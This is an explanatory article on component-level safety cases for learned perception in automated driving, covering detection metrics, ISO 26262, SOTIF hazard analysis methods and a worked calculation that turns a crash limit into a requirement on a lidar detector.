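# Component-Level Safety Cases for Learned Perception and Multimodal AI

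## What is a component-level safety case, and why make one for a learned component?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations already require one. A component-level safety case makes the same kind of argument for one part of a larger system. Here that part is learned perception, which is software that turns camera, radar or lidar (laser-ranging) data into a list of nearby objects, and that learns to do this from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of the worked examples come from automated driving.

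Any safety case contains a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim is a statement someone could dispute, such as "this pedestrian detector is safe enough for this car on these roads". The evidence consists of test reports, analyses and design records. The argument explains why the evidence makes the claim believable, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Even excellent test results need an argument for why performance on the test data shows that the detector is safe enough on the road.

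### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a community body in England, now publishes the definition. Under SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is a "goal" and goes in a rectangle. A reference to evidence is a "solution" and goes in a circle. The conditions under which a claim holds are its "context", in a box with rounded ends. An arrow with a solid head runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head runs from a claim to its context. A four-node case for a pedestrian detector, with invented numbers, could look like this:

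| Node | Text inside it | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| G1 (goal) | The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe for its role in this car | none leads to it; this is the top claim |
| C1 (context) | City streets, daylight, speeds up to 50 km/h | hollow, from G1 |
| G2 (goal) | The detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres | solid, from G1 |
| Sn1 (solution) | Test report on 20,000 labelled images from such streets | solid, from G2 |

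Each arrow represents a claim that a reviewer can dispute. The arrow from G2 to Sn1 represents the claim that the test report is enough to establish the 95% figure, and a reviewer can check whether the images really resemble the streets in C1. The arrow from G1 to G2 represents the claim that finding 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres is enough for safety. The reviewer should be much more doubtful of this one, because the argument doesn't explain the choice of 95% or 40 metres, or address pedestrians that the detector reports where nobody is standing. To fill such gaps, GSN also has a parallelogram (a "strategy"), which describes the reasoning between two goals, and an oval, which marks an assumption that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Drawing an argument this way doesn't make it true, as SCSC itself warns, but it lets a critic identify which arrow fails.

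The step from G2 up to G1 is a linking argument that connects a safety target for the system to something measurable about the component. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier safety cases for whole automated vehicles and for single learned components, and found that hardly anyone had worked out how to connect the two.

### Where the learned part sits

The classical automated car is a chain of modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides it into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. As a car approaches a crossing, its camera takes perhaps 30 pictures a second. The detector, a neural network, draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it "pedestrian", "car" and so on. A tracker links each object's boxes across successive pictures and gives the object a position and a speed, and a prediction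 module estimates where it is heading. The planner then chooses a path and a speed for the car, and the controller turns the plan into pressure on the brakes.

Learned models can appear at several of these stages. The detector is the standard example because rules for recognising a pedestrian are so hard to write. The detector passes little information to the stages after it, and this matters for a safety case. The planner receives only a list of objects, not the image. Kapse considers this a weakness because a box and a label leave out context that could help the planner, and because an early error carries through to later stages. The same narrow interface also makes the component separable. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, say that the modular design makes debugging easier and lets engineers replace one part without changing the others.

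### How testers score a detection

To score a detector, testers need images on which people have already drawn the true boxes. They then measure how well each predicted box agrees with a true one, usually by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one box covers

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and the combined area is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) gives the usual rule for a true positive as an IoU of at least 0.5 and the correct class, which this detection meets. If the box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would drop to 0.33. The tester would then record both a false positive, because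 the detector's box matches nothing, and a false negative, because the pedestrian has no matching box.

The threshold is a convention, and it differs between benchmarks. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the scoring page of the KITTI driving benchmark, sets it at 50% overlap for pedestrians and cyclists but 70% for cars, so an IoU of 0.6 counts as a detection for a pedestrian but not for a car. The *nuScenes* (2019) benchmark matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by overlap, because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small position error can bring the overlap to zero, even when the box is accurate enough to brake for. A reader therefore needs to know what counted as a miss to interpret a safety case that says "the detector missed 5% of pedestrians".

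From the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) come two rates:

Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

If 100 pedestrians appear in the test images and the detector finds 90 of them but also reports 30 who aren't there, recall is 90% and precision is 75%. Precision and recall trade off against each other. A detector gives every box a confidence score, and discarding the low-confidence boxes leaves fewer false detections but more missed pedestrians. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP), the main figure on most benchmarks, is the mean of average precision over all object classes.

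Missing a pedestrian or cyclist is generally more dangerous than detecting one who isn't there, so *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) puts recall first. False detections can still hurt people, since a car that stops for nothing may be hit from behind. Plain recall counts a miss the same at any distance, but Salay and colleagues point out that missing a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while missing the same vehicle far away may be harmless.

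Paterson and colleagues write requirements for a stop-sign detector that take some of this into account. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path, and the chance of reporting a sign that doesn't exist must stay below 1% in each frame. Such percentages don't mean much without knowing how later components use the detector's output. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate would produce a false detection about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if a later stage waits for several detections before it acts. Paterson and colleagues assume a decision component that has many frames to work with.

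### Broken parts, and parts that aren't good enough

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018, and the listing for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* shows a third edition in draft. The standard covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming bug. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Higher levels require more rigorous development.

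A detector can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk even when the camera and processor work and the code runs as its programmers intended, because the function isn't good enough for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, deals with harm of this kind. ISO accepts that such a shortcoming could be called a design fault, but treats it separately because the countermeasures differ. The older standard assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it, but with a learned detector, nobody yet knows whether the intended function is safe.

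### Why the older standard fits badly

A learned detector runs on ordinary chips and can have ordinary faults, so ISO 26262 still applies to it. The difficulty is with the standard's software part. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the 2011 edition and found that it relies on engineers specifying a component's behaviour completely, then refining the specification step by step into code and checking each step against the one before. That works for a window-lift controller, but "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People can recognize pedestrians by sight, but no list of necessary and sufficient conditions covers wheelchairs, carnival costumes and a child half hidden behind a bin.

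A specification is meant to settle what should happen in a potentially infinite set of cases, including those nobody has collected. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) rejects the idea that the training set is the specification, and I think that idea misses the point of having a specification.

Partial specifications are still possible. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which can filter out some false detections.

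Reading the code doesn't help much either. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group of aerospace, rail and car companies, explains that data determine what a learned component does, whereas classical software follows written instructions. An inspector who reads the source code of a neural network that detects pedestrians finds multiplications and additions that would look much the same in a tumour detector. The network detects pedestrians because of a very large set of numbers produced by training, which nobody can review line by line.

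Paterson and colleagues hold that established software assurance methods do not apply to learned components, but Salay and colleagues found that some do. Of the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units, they judged that about 40% have no meaning for a trained model (a rule against reusing variable names, for instance). Others carry over directly, mostly those that treat the unit as a black box, and some need adapting. However, the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong mostly to the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

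ISO has since tried to fill the gap with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts both earlier standards to AI components. It centres on an assurance argument, much like a safety case, that each project has to construct for itself. It contains no detailed list of properties that every AI component must have, on the grounds that the applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast.

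### Why a separate case for the component

Arguing for safety directly from the behaviour of the whole car, without a separate case for the component, would require a great deal of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per million miles, a developer needs about three million miles without a crash. Salay and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect direct evidence even for the narrower claim about crashes caused by misperception.

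Developers often retrain the detector, and each time the miles already logged were driven with the old version. Salay and colleagues note that training twice on the same training set can produce different models, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an old assessment. Testers can run a new detector over stored images far more cheaply than they can send a fleet back onto the road.

The other reason is that a carmaker may buy its perception software from a supplier that sells to several carmakers and knows little about any one car's brakes. *The missing link* has three authors from DENSO, a Japanese parts supplier. ISO 21448 has separate provisions for development split between companies and for elements "out of context", meaning parts that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. Such a supplier can't write the safety case for the whole car, but it can write one for the detector,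 provided that the carmaker can use it.

A component-level safety case for the detector assumes that engineers can bound its contribution to harm without examining the rest of the car. Salay and colleagues express that contribution as a probability, P<sub>C</sub>(MCrash), the chance that a randomly chosen moment of driving with component C is a crash caused by earlier misperceptions. The safety case's top claim is that this probability stays below a set limit. This claim assumes that all other parts of the car work as designed. Engineers can loosen that assumption, for example by allowing for a certain rate of camera failures, but they then have to account for that rate in the rest of the argument.

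Judging a detector without examining everything else in the car still requires knowing some facts about the rest of it. Whether a miss at 60 metres matters depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how many frames the tracker needs. Changing the planner changes the crash probability even if the detector and its misses stay the same. A component-level safety case therefore assumes that a short list of such facts is enough, and that they stay the same while the detector changes.

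A component-level safety case also requires the detector to be a separate component. Salay and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that when a single network learns to steer directly from camera images, the separate unit "no longer exists", and they recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs. Much of the industry has since moved towards them. By 2024–2025, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular systems, and in 2024 Tesla replaced its whole chain from camera to controls with one network. In such a car, no detector passes a list of bounding boxes to a planner, so there is no detector output to test against a requirement such as "95% of pedestrians within 40 metres".

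## How does an analysis of the intended function find what a perception component cannot do?

When a car has a separate detector, engineers can test the detector's output, but first they have to work out which situations to test it in. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sets out a procedure for this based on two concepts. A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can lead to harm even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world that causes such a limit to produce dangerous behaviour.

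Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, go through the standard clause by clause. Its main steps are these:

1. Engineers specify the function. They write down the driving policy, the design of the system and its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it has to work.
2. They identify hazards at the level of the whole car, without asking about causes yet. They rate each hazard and set a criterion for acceptable risk.
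3. For each hazard that could injure someone and that people can't easily avert, they look for the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind it, and estimate how the system would respond.
4. Where the risk is too high, they modify the function and go back to step 1.
5. They verify that the system copes with the hazardous scenarios they know about.
6. They search for hazardous scenarios they don't know about.
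7. They judge the risk that remains. If it is acceptable they release the system, and keep looking for new problems while it is in use.

Unsatisfactory results in the last three steps also lead back to modification, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows in its safety case for a simulated emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

Step 2 begins with what the car should do. Czarnecki and Kuwajima take "braking for a stationary vehicle ahead" and apply prompts such as "no", "less" and "more". With "no", the car fails to brake; with "less", it brakes too weakly; and with "more", it brakes so hard that the driver behind runs into it. Teams sometimes leave a component out of this exercise because the older standard, ISO 26262, rated it QM (quality management), which is below the lowest safety level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework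 for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) calls this a misunderstanding. The QM rating comes from an analysis of malfunctions, so it isn't evidence that the component performs well enough when nothing malfunctions.

In step 3, an insufficiency can be in the specification or in the performance. If engineers specify a detection range of 40 metres for roads where cars need 70 metres to stop, the specification is insufficient even if the detector meets it. The performance is insufficient if the range is right but the detector misses too many obstacles. The triggering condition is usually a combination of circumstances, such as an obstacle with an unusual shape in heavy rain.

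Czarnecki and Kuwajima narrow the search by considering whether each circumstance changes what the sensors receive and whether it affects if the car's mistake causes harm. An obstacle in the lane does both. The obstacle's colour changes the camera image but doesn't affect whether a mistake causes harm. A slippery road makes a crash more likely but, on their account, doesn't change the image. Only circumstances that change the sensor input can trigger a detector's weakness, so an analyst looking for triggering conditions can ignore road friction, but an analyst rating the hazard has to consider it.

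### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list by number. The examples here are invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian at noon on a clear street | Area 2: a pedestrian in front of a low sun |
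| Unknown | Area 4: someone carrying a mattress, whom nobody has tested and the detector finds | Area 3: someone carrying a mattress, whom nobody has tested and the detector misses |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. When a tester discovers that the detector misses the person with the mattress, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. The risk falls only when engineers change the system so that it handles the scenario safely, which moves the scenario to area 1, or narrow the ODD so that the car no longer drives in such conditions.

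A known scenario can also become unknown again. A retrained detector may miss a pedestrian whom the old version found, so the scenario is unknown until somebody repeats the test. Patel and colleagues mention that seasons, ageing sensors and new traffic patterns also make the images a car receives drift away from the ones its developers trained on.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes these areas in machine learning terms. It gives samples outside the training distribution as an example of unknown hazardous inputs, and samples outside the ODD as an example of known hazardous inputs. These examples are too simple to serve as definitions. A detector can correctly handle an image unlike its training data, and it can miss an ordinary pedestrian of a kind that is common in its training set. Low sun is a known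 problem well inside the ODD of nearly any car.

### Getting inside the component

Mohseni and colleagues note that the standard treats a learned model as a black box. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also criticise the standard for recommending that the system's architecture be analysed for insufficiencies without giving a concrete method. Engineers have borrowed several methods from older industries.

One method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which was first used in chemical plants. Analysts split a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and apply a fixed set of guide words to every parameter to prompt ideas about how it could deviate. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the method to computer vision. They modelled vision as a flow of information that starts at a light source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, bounces off objects, and goes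 through the camera's optics and electronics to an algorithm. Anything that loses information along the way counts as a hazard. They split this flow into seven locations with a total of 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words to each parameter, which gave 884 combinations. The work took a year and produced 947 distinct entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

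The combination "light source, intensity, more" leads to overexposed objects. "Aperture, where else" leads to a ghost image, in which light bouncing between the lenses projects the outline of the aperture into the picture. The algorithm may mistake that outline for an object. Few engineers would think of this problem from reviewing a list of missed pedestrians.

Zendel and colleagues then tested whether the list identifies real difficulties. They used stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates depth by matching two pictures of the same scene. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant to this task and looked for them in three public test sets. KITTI contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. The experts outlined the hazardous areas in the images, and the team ran six algorithms on them. On every test set, every algorithm had a higher error rate inside the outlines than over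 the whole image, by a factor of between 1.05 and 2.23.

The main weakness is that KITTI's reference depth comes from a laser scanner. Reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb the laser as well as the camera, so the reference data are sparsest where the testers most need them. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), a follow-up, covered five datasets and nine algorithms and again found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. However, matching two pictures is a different task from recognising a pedestrian. The checklist is useful for finding failures caused by the physics of the image, but much less so when a detector fails because its training set contained hardly any wheelchairs.

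*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes four stages of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA): listing the ways a part can fail, working out the causes and effects of each failure, ranking the failures by probability and severity, and fixing the worst. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki adapted FMEA to classifiers in 2019. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), their method, CFMEA, identifies the failure modes of a perception model and the level of risk each one poses.

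This kind of table suits classifiers because their possible confusions can be counted. With five classes, including "background", a classifier can mistake one class for another in 5 × 4 = 20 ways. These confusions can be ranked by severity, since mistaking a car for a truck hardly matters to a planner that brakes for both, while mistaking a pedestrian for background can kill someone. CV-HAZOP's long list lacks such a ranking, but the ranking doesn't identify what in the street would cause the confusion.

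*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) extends the table backwards for a pedestrian detector, from each class of error to an insufficiency in the model, its cause and a countermeasure. It traces some false negatives to a lack of robustness and some wrong classifications to poor generalisation. One remedy for poor generalisation is more balanced training data. The paper recommends working in both directions, from possible weaknesses forward to errors and from observed errors back to their causes. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck company Torc, goes back further, applying the analysis to each of eleven steps in developing a model, beginning with the request for data. At that first step, an analyst could notice that the request doesn't include pictures taken at sunset.

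In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers first draw the car as a control loop in which the planner commands the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and the sensors and detector send information back to the planner. For each command, they consider when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it unnecessarily, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon. Then they trace which information would lead the planner to make each of these errors.

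STPA can expose hazards in which the detector makes no error. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker waits for ten detections before passing the pedestrian on, and by then the car is too close to stop. Neither a table of misclassifications nor a list of optical effects would include this hazard. Among the studies that Patel and colleagues review, Celik and colleagues use STPA to derive requirements for learned perception, and Kaneko and colleagues use it to analyse a neural network together with the system around it. STPA requires someone who can model the control loop. It won't reveal effects such as lens ghosts on its own, so detailed data about the detector's weaknesses have to come from elsewhere.

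### A worked example: low sun

A car drives west on a city street shortly before sunset, and a pedestrian steps onto a crossing. The table shows, step by step, how the sun leads to the injury.

| Link in the chain | What happens | Where an analyst would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The sun stands just above the road, behind the pedestrian | CV-HAZOP: light source, intensity, "more" |
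| Functional insufficiency | The image sensor saturates around the sun, and few training images show people against glare | CV-HAZOP for the sensor, FMEA of the development steps for the data |
| Wrong output | The detector draws no box around the pedestrian for many frames in a row | Classifier FMEA: pedestrian taken for background |
| Vehicle behaviour | The planner receives an empty road and doesn't brake | STPA: braking command missing when needed |
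| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian at nearly full speed | Hazard identification for the whole car |
| Countermeasure | A radar or lidar covers the same area, and the car slows down when glare blinds the camera | Modification of the function |

More training images with glare would help where the pedestrian is faint but still visible. Where the sensor has saturated, however, the pixels around the sun are all white, and no amount of training will make it possible to detect a person from those pixels. The table therefore proposes a second sensor and a lower speed. Slowing down creates another risk because drivers behind may not expect it, so the new function goes through the analysis again.

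Low sun can also cause the opposite error. The lens ghost from CV-HAZOP may look like an obstacle and make the car brake unnecessarily. If engineers respond to the missed pedestrian by making the detector accept fainter evidence, it will probably mistake more ghosts for obstacles.

The number of consecutive missed frames also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima ran an automated driving system in a simulator, had it approach a stationary vehicle, and suppressed its detections of that vehicle for a set number of consecutive frames at the worst moment. With 23 missing frames, none of 100 runs ended in a collision. With 24 frames, 17% did, and with 27, all of them did. Low sun could therefore be harmless when it flashes between two buildings but deadly on a long straight street, so the triggering condition on the list should be "low sun for longer than so many frames". These figures apply to one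 system in one manoeuvre, and a car with different brakes and a different tracker will have a different limit.

### What the research covers

Patel and colleagues set out to find how far research on SOTIF had come. They searched databases such as IEEE Xplore and SAE Mobilus under PRISMA, a standard protocol for literature reviews, and got 1,014 hits. Removing duplicates and unsuitable records left 550, reading titles and abstracts cut these to 204, and a quality check left 96. They then discarded 44 that they judged redundant and reviewed 51 studies published between 2018 and 2023. (96 minus 44 is 52; the paper doesn't account for the missing one.)

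The review identifies two gaps. Researchers pay too little attention to how human drivers interact with automated systems, and they have no common criteria for judging whether a SOTIF measure works. The second gap matters more here, because if one team finds triggering conditions with STPA and another with a checklist, there is no agreed way to judge whose list is better. The review also reports that many methods have had little testing: one team tried its method on a single emergency-braking function, another studied no weather except fog, and several tested only in simulation.

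The search required the words "SOTIF" or "ISO 21448" and excluded everything before 2018, so CV-HAZOP could not appear among the 51, although it is directly relevant to triggering conditions.

Multimodal models might reasonably be used to write the list, since the internet data they are trained on includes more odd street scenes than any committee has seen, but the evidence is thin. Patel and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a language model, given structured prompts, produced relevant safety goals for a hazard analysis. They add that the model can be wrong and needs human oversight, and they give no accuracy figure. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) tests ten vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on PeSOTIF, a set of images chosen for difficult conditions, and compares them with two specialised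 detectors. This measures how well the models locate objects in difficult conditions, and a model could do that well but still be poor at naming such conditions in advance.

The accuracy of the list itself would be hard to measure. Experts can measure precision by reviewing a model's suggestions and counting how many make sense. Measuring recall requires a complete list of triggering conditions for comparison. The best available substitute is to hide part of an existing list and count how many of the hidden conditions the model recovers, but this does not measure whether the model finds conditions that the existing list lacks.

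### Can the list ever be complete?

The main objection to the whole procedure is that a team can apply every guide word, rank every confusion and draw the full control loop, and still not know whether something is missing. Going through 884 combinations guarantees that somebody considered each of them, but not that 52 parameters describe everything that can happen to light in a street. Zendel and colleagues say that their checklist "is not considered final", and Zendel's later dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, puts it at over 1,000 entries. If a test set covers 70% of the relevant entries, nobody knows what share of real-world hazards it covers.

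Changing the detector can also make the list out of date. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, from the University of Waterloo, tested two driving networks, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions including bad weather, bad light and camera failures. When cameras failed, UniAD reported no objects, while ST-P3 produced noisy output. The paper also trained predictors of when a network was becoming dangerous. Predictors trained on severe conditions also worked on milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly on severe ones. So if the evidence for a "rain" entry comes from drizzle, the entry shouldn't count as covering heavy rain.

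Defenders of SOTIF can answer that a safety case can rest on an incomplete list as long as the missing part contributes little risk. Czarnecki and Kuwajima reserve a share of the permitted crash rate for situations that the analysts overlooked, and propose estimating it from published catalogues of scenarios. This works only if another team has already recorded the overlooked situation in a catalogue.

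Field monitoring can reveal limitations that the analysis missed, because vehicles on the road encounter situations the analysts didn't imagine. But a detector that misses a pedestrian leaves no record of one, so someone has to notice the miss by other means, such as lidar data that conflict with the camera's, a driver braking suddenly, or a crash.

Once a fleet does record its misses, statistics can estimate how often new conditions still appear. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing, fits the problem:

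chance that the next failure has an unlisted cause ≈ n<sub>1</sub> ÷ N

Here N is the number of failures recorded so far, and n<sub>1</sub> is the number of causes that have occurred exactly once. Many one-off causes suggest that many others haven't been seen yet. Suppose engineers have sorted 2,000 recorded misses by triggering condition, and 40 conditions occur only once. Then about 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2%, of future misses will come from conditions that aren't on the list yet.

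The estimate assumes that the next failures come from the same roads, seasons and detector version as the last ones. A doctoral thesis by Adee stresses that automated cars drive in a continually changing environment, which breaks this assumption. The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the causes. If they list "low sun" and "low sun on a wet road" separately, more causes will appear only once and the estimate will be higher. The formula also counts failures without weighing them by severity, so the remaining 2% could include the worst crashes. Even so, it replaces an unanswerable question about completeness with one that a reviewer can check against data. A developer can use the estimate to defend only the claim that new triggering conditions have become rare for this detector on these roads.

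### Deliberate attacks

SOTIF covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but Borg and colleagues point out that it explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks, such as a pattern designed to make a detector misread a sign. The list of triggers therefore omits these attacks, which Mohseni and colleagues also classify as a security issue rather than a safety issue.

The division between safety hazards and security threats is less clear in practice. A sticker on a stop sign may cause the same misreading whether a child or an attacker put it there. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists adversarial inputs both in its table of safety hazards and in a separate threat analysis, where it rates attacks on sensor data as high-risk and calls for strong countermeasures such as adversarial training, sensor fusion or detection at run time. The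 threat analysis also includes a failure caused by a shift in the data, with no attacker involved.

Attacks are still worth analysing separately. Engineers can use the calendar and a map to estimate how often low sun will occur. But an attacker looks for an input that makes the component fail and can repeat it at every crossing, so the rarity of such inputs so far is weak evidence that they will stay rare.

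## How is a limit on crashes turned into a requirement on a detector?

Engineers can use a list of dangerous situations to decide where to test a detector, but not how good it has to be. For that they need an argument linking the detector's performance to the car's crash rate, which Salay and colleagues found missing from earlier safety cases. One of their examples is a 2021 template by Bloomfield and colleagues, with sample claims that the car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain any. A car with that detector might rarely crash if the other 13% are single frames scattered over many approaches to traffic lights, but it could crash far more than 89 times per million miles if they make up whole approaches in which the detector never finds the light.

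Salay and colleagues propose a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Engineers start with the permitted probability of a crash and split it into smaller probabilities. They stop when each one is something they can look up, such as how often it rains, or something testers can measure on labelled frames.

### How the template splits the limit

The first split is by scenario. A hazardous scenario here is a stretch of driving in which one particular mistake by the car, such as failing to brake behind a stopped vehicle, leads to a crash. Each scenario gets a share of the permitted probability:

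limit for the detector ≥ share for overlooked scenarios + share for scenario 1 + share for scenario 2 + …

Salay and colleagues call this a "risk budget". If two scenarios overlap, engineers treat the overlap as a separate scenario so that they can add the shares. The share for overlooked scenarios can again come from a published catalogue. The paper suggests a US government catalogue that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. However, that figure comes from human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that people don't, for example by mistaking a billboard for a lorry.

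Within a scenario, engineers work out the misperception pattern, meaning the sequences of detector errors that would cause the mistake. The scenario's share is then a product:

share for a scenario ≥ P(scenario) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

Changing the detector mainly affects the middle factor. Engineers can get the first factor from traffic data, and they can set the last to 1 if they would rather overestimate the risk than study that factor. They also have to show that misperception can't cause a crash in this scenario without the pattern, because the product of the factors wouldn't count those crashes.

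The middle factor varies with circumstances such as glare, which change how often the detector errs but not how the car moves. Salay and colleagues call these perception-only conditions, and split the factor again:

P(pattern, given the scenario) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(pattern, given the condition)

Both probabilities on the right are also conditional on the scenario, since rain, for example, is more common on slippery roads. Engineers can choose the conditions from a checklist such as CV-HAZOP and find out how common they are from weather services or vehicle sales figures.

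A pattern is a sequence of errors, but testers score a detector frame by frame. The last step therefore uses a formula to convert the error rate in single frames into the probability of the pattern. Salay and colleagues allow a different formula for each condition, because errors in successive frames aren't always related in the same way. Suppose a detector slightly misplaces an oncoming car. An error caused by rain may come and go at random, but one caused by the car's reflective surface will recur in frame after frame.

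What testers finally measure is a "risk-aware" metric:

hazardous error rate = test frames with a hazardous error ÷ all test frames from this scenario and condition

The formula in the paper has the sign reversed, so it would count the frames without such an error, but the paper's results follow the definition given here. Unlike plain recall, this metric counts a missed van at the kerb only if the van matters in the scenario.

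### Worked example: a stopped car ahead

The team tried the template on PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. The imagined car drives at up to 40 km/h through a small German city in daylight and clear summer weather, and its detector processes ten frames a second.

At 40 km/h, or 11.11 metres per second, the car needs about 31 metres to stop comfortably. It must also leave a 4-metre gap, so it starts braking about 35 metres from the stopped car and comes to rest after 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If the stopped car disappears from the planner's list of objects during that time, the planner treats the road as empty and, in the worst case, accelerates as hard as the car can.

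Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that an interruption in detection is most dangerous when the moving car is 19.65 metres from the stopped car and has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. If it then accelerates fully for 0.48 seconds, it reaches about 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking takes 15.4 metres. A noticeably longer interruption ends in a collision.

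At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to 5 frames. The tracker drops a car only after the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times to cause a crash. This number applies to one car and one tracker. In the simulator runs described in the previous section, it took 24 missing frames to cause a crash.

The team defined the pattern as at least 14 misses, consecutive or not, in at most 55 frames. Some harmless sequences fit this definition, such as two separate runs of nine misses, but the team counted all of them as crashes.

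If the detector misses the car with probability p in each frame, and every miss is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the probability of the pattern:

P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) = sum from m = 14 to 55 of C(55, m) × p<sup>m</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>55 − m</sup>

C(55, m) is the number of ways to choose m frames from 55. To estimate p, the team took frames with a car ahead from the KITTI benchmark. They separated crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) from ordinary ones and added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

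| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2.06 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| Upper bound on how common such scenes are | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the risk per encounter | 1.12 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 8.86 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |

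The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or about one crash in 10,000 encounters with a stopped car. The team assumed one encounter at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 (0.0022) ends an encounter. Multiplying this fraction by the crash rate per encounter gives 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, the bound on the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash of this kind.

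### What the bound means on the road

The figure of 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> applies to a single moment, and the car goes through ten such moments every second. One crash in 10,000 encounters, with an encounter every 500 metres, is a crash every 5,000 km, or every 125 hours at the speed limit, from this hazard alone. A target of one crash per million miles would be about 320 times stricter. The calculation therefore falls far short of showing that the detector is safe. Salay and colleagues set no target and offer the case study as a demonstration of the method, so this is not an objection to the template.

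The bound doesn't show that the detector is dangerous, either. If the team had used the measured rates without the margins, the same formulas would have given a crash about every 850,000 km.

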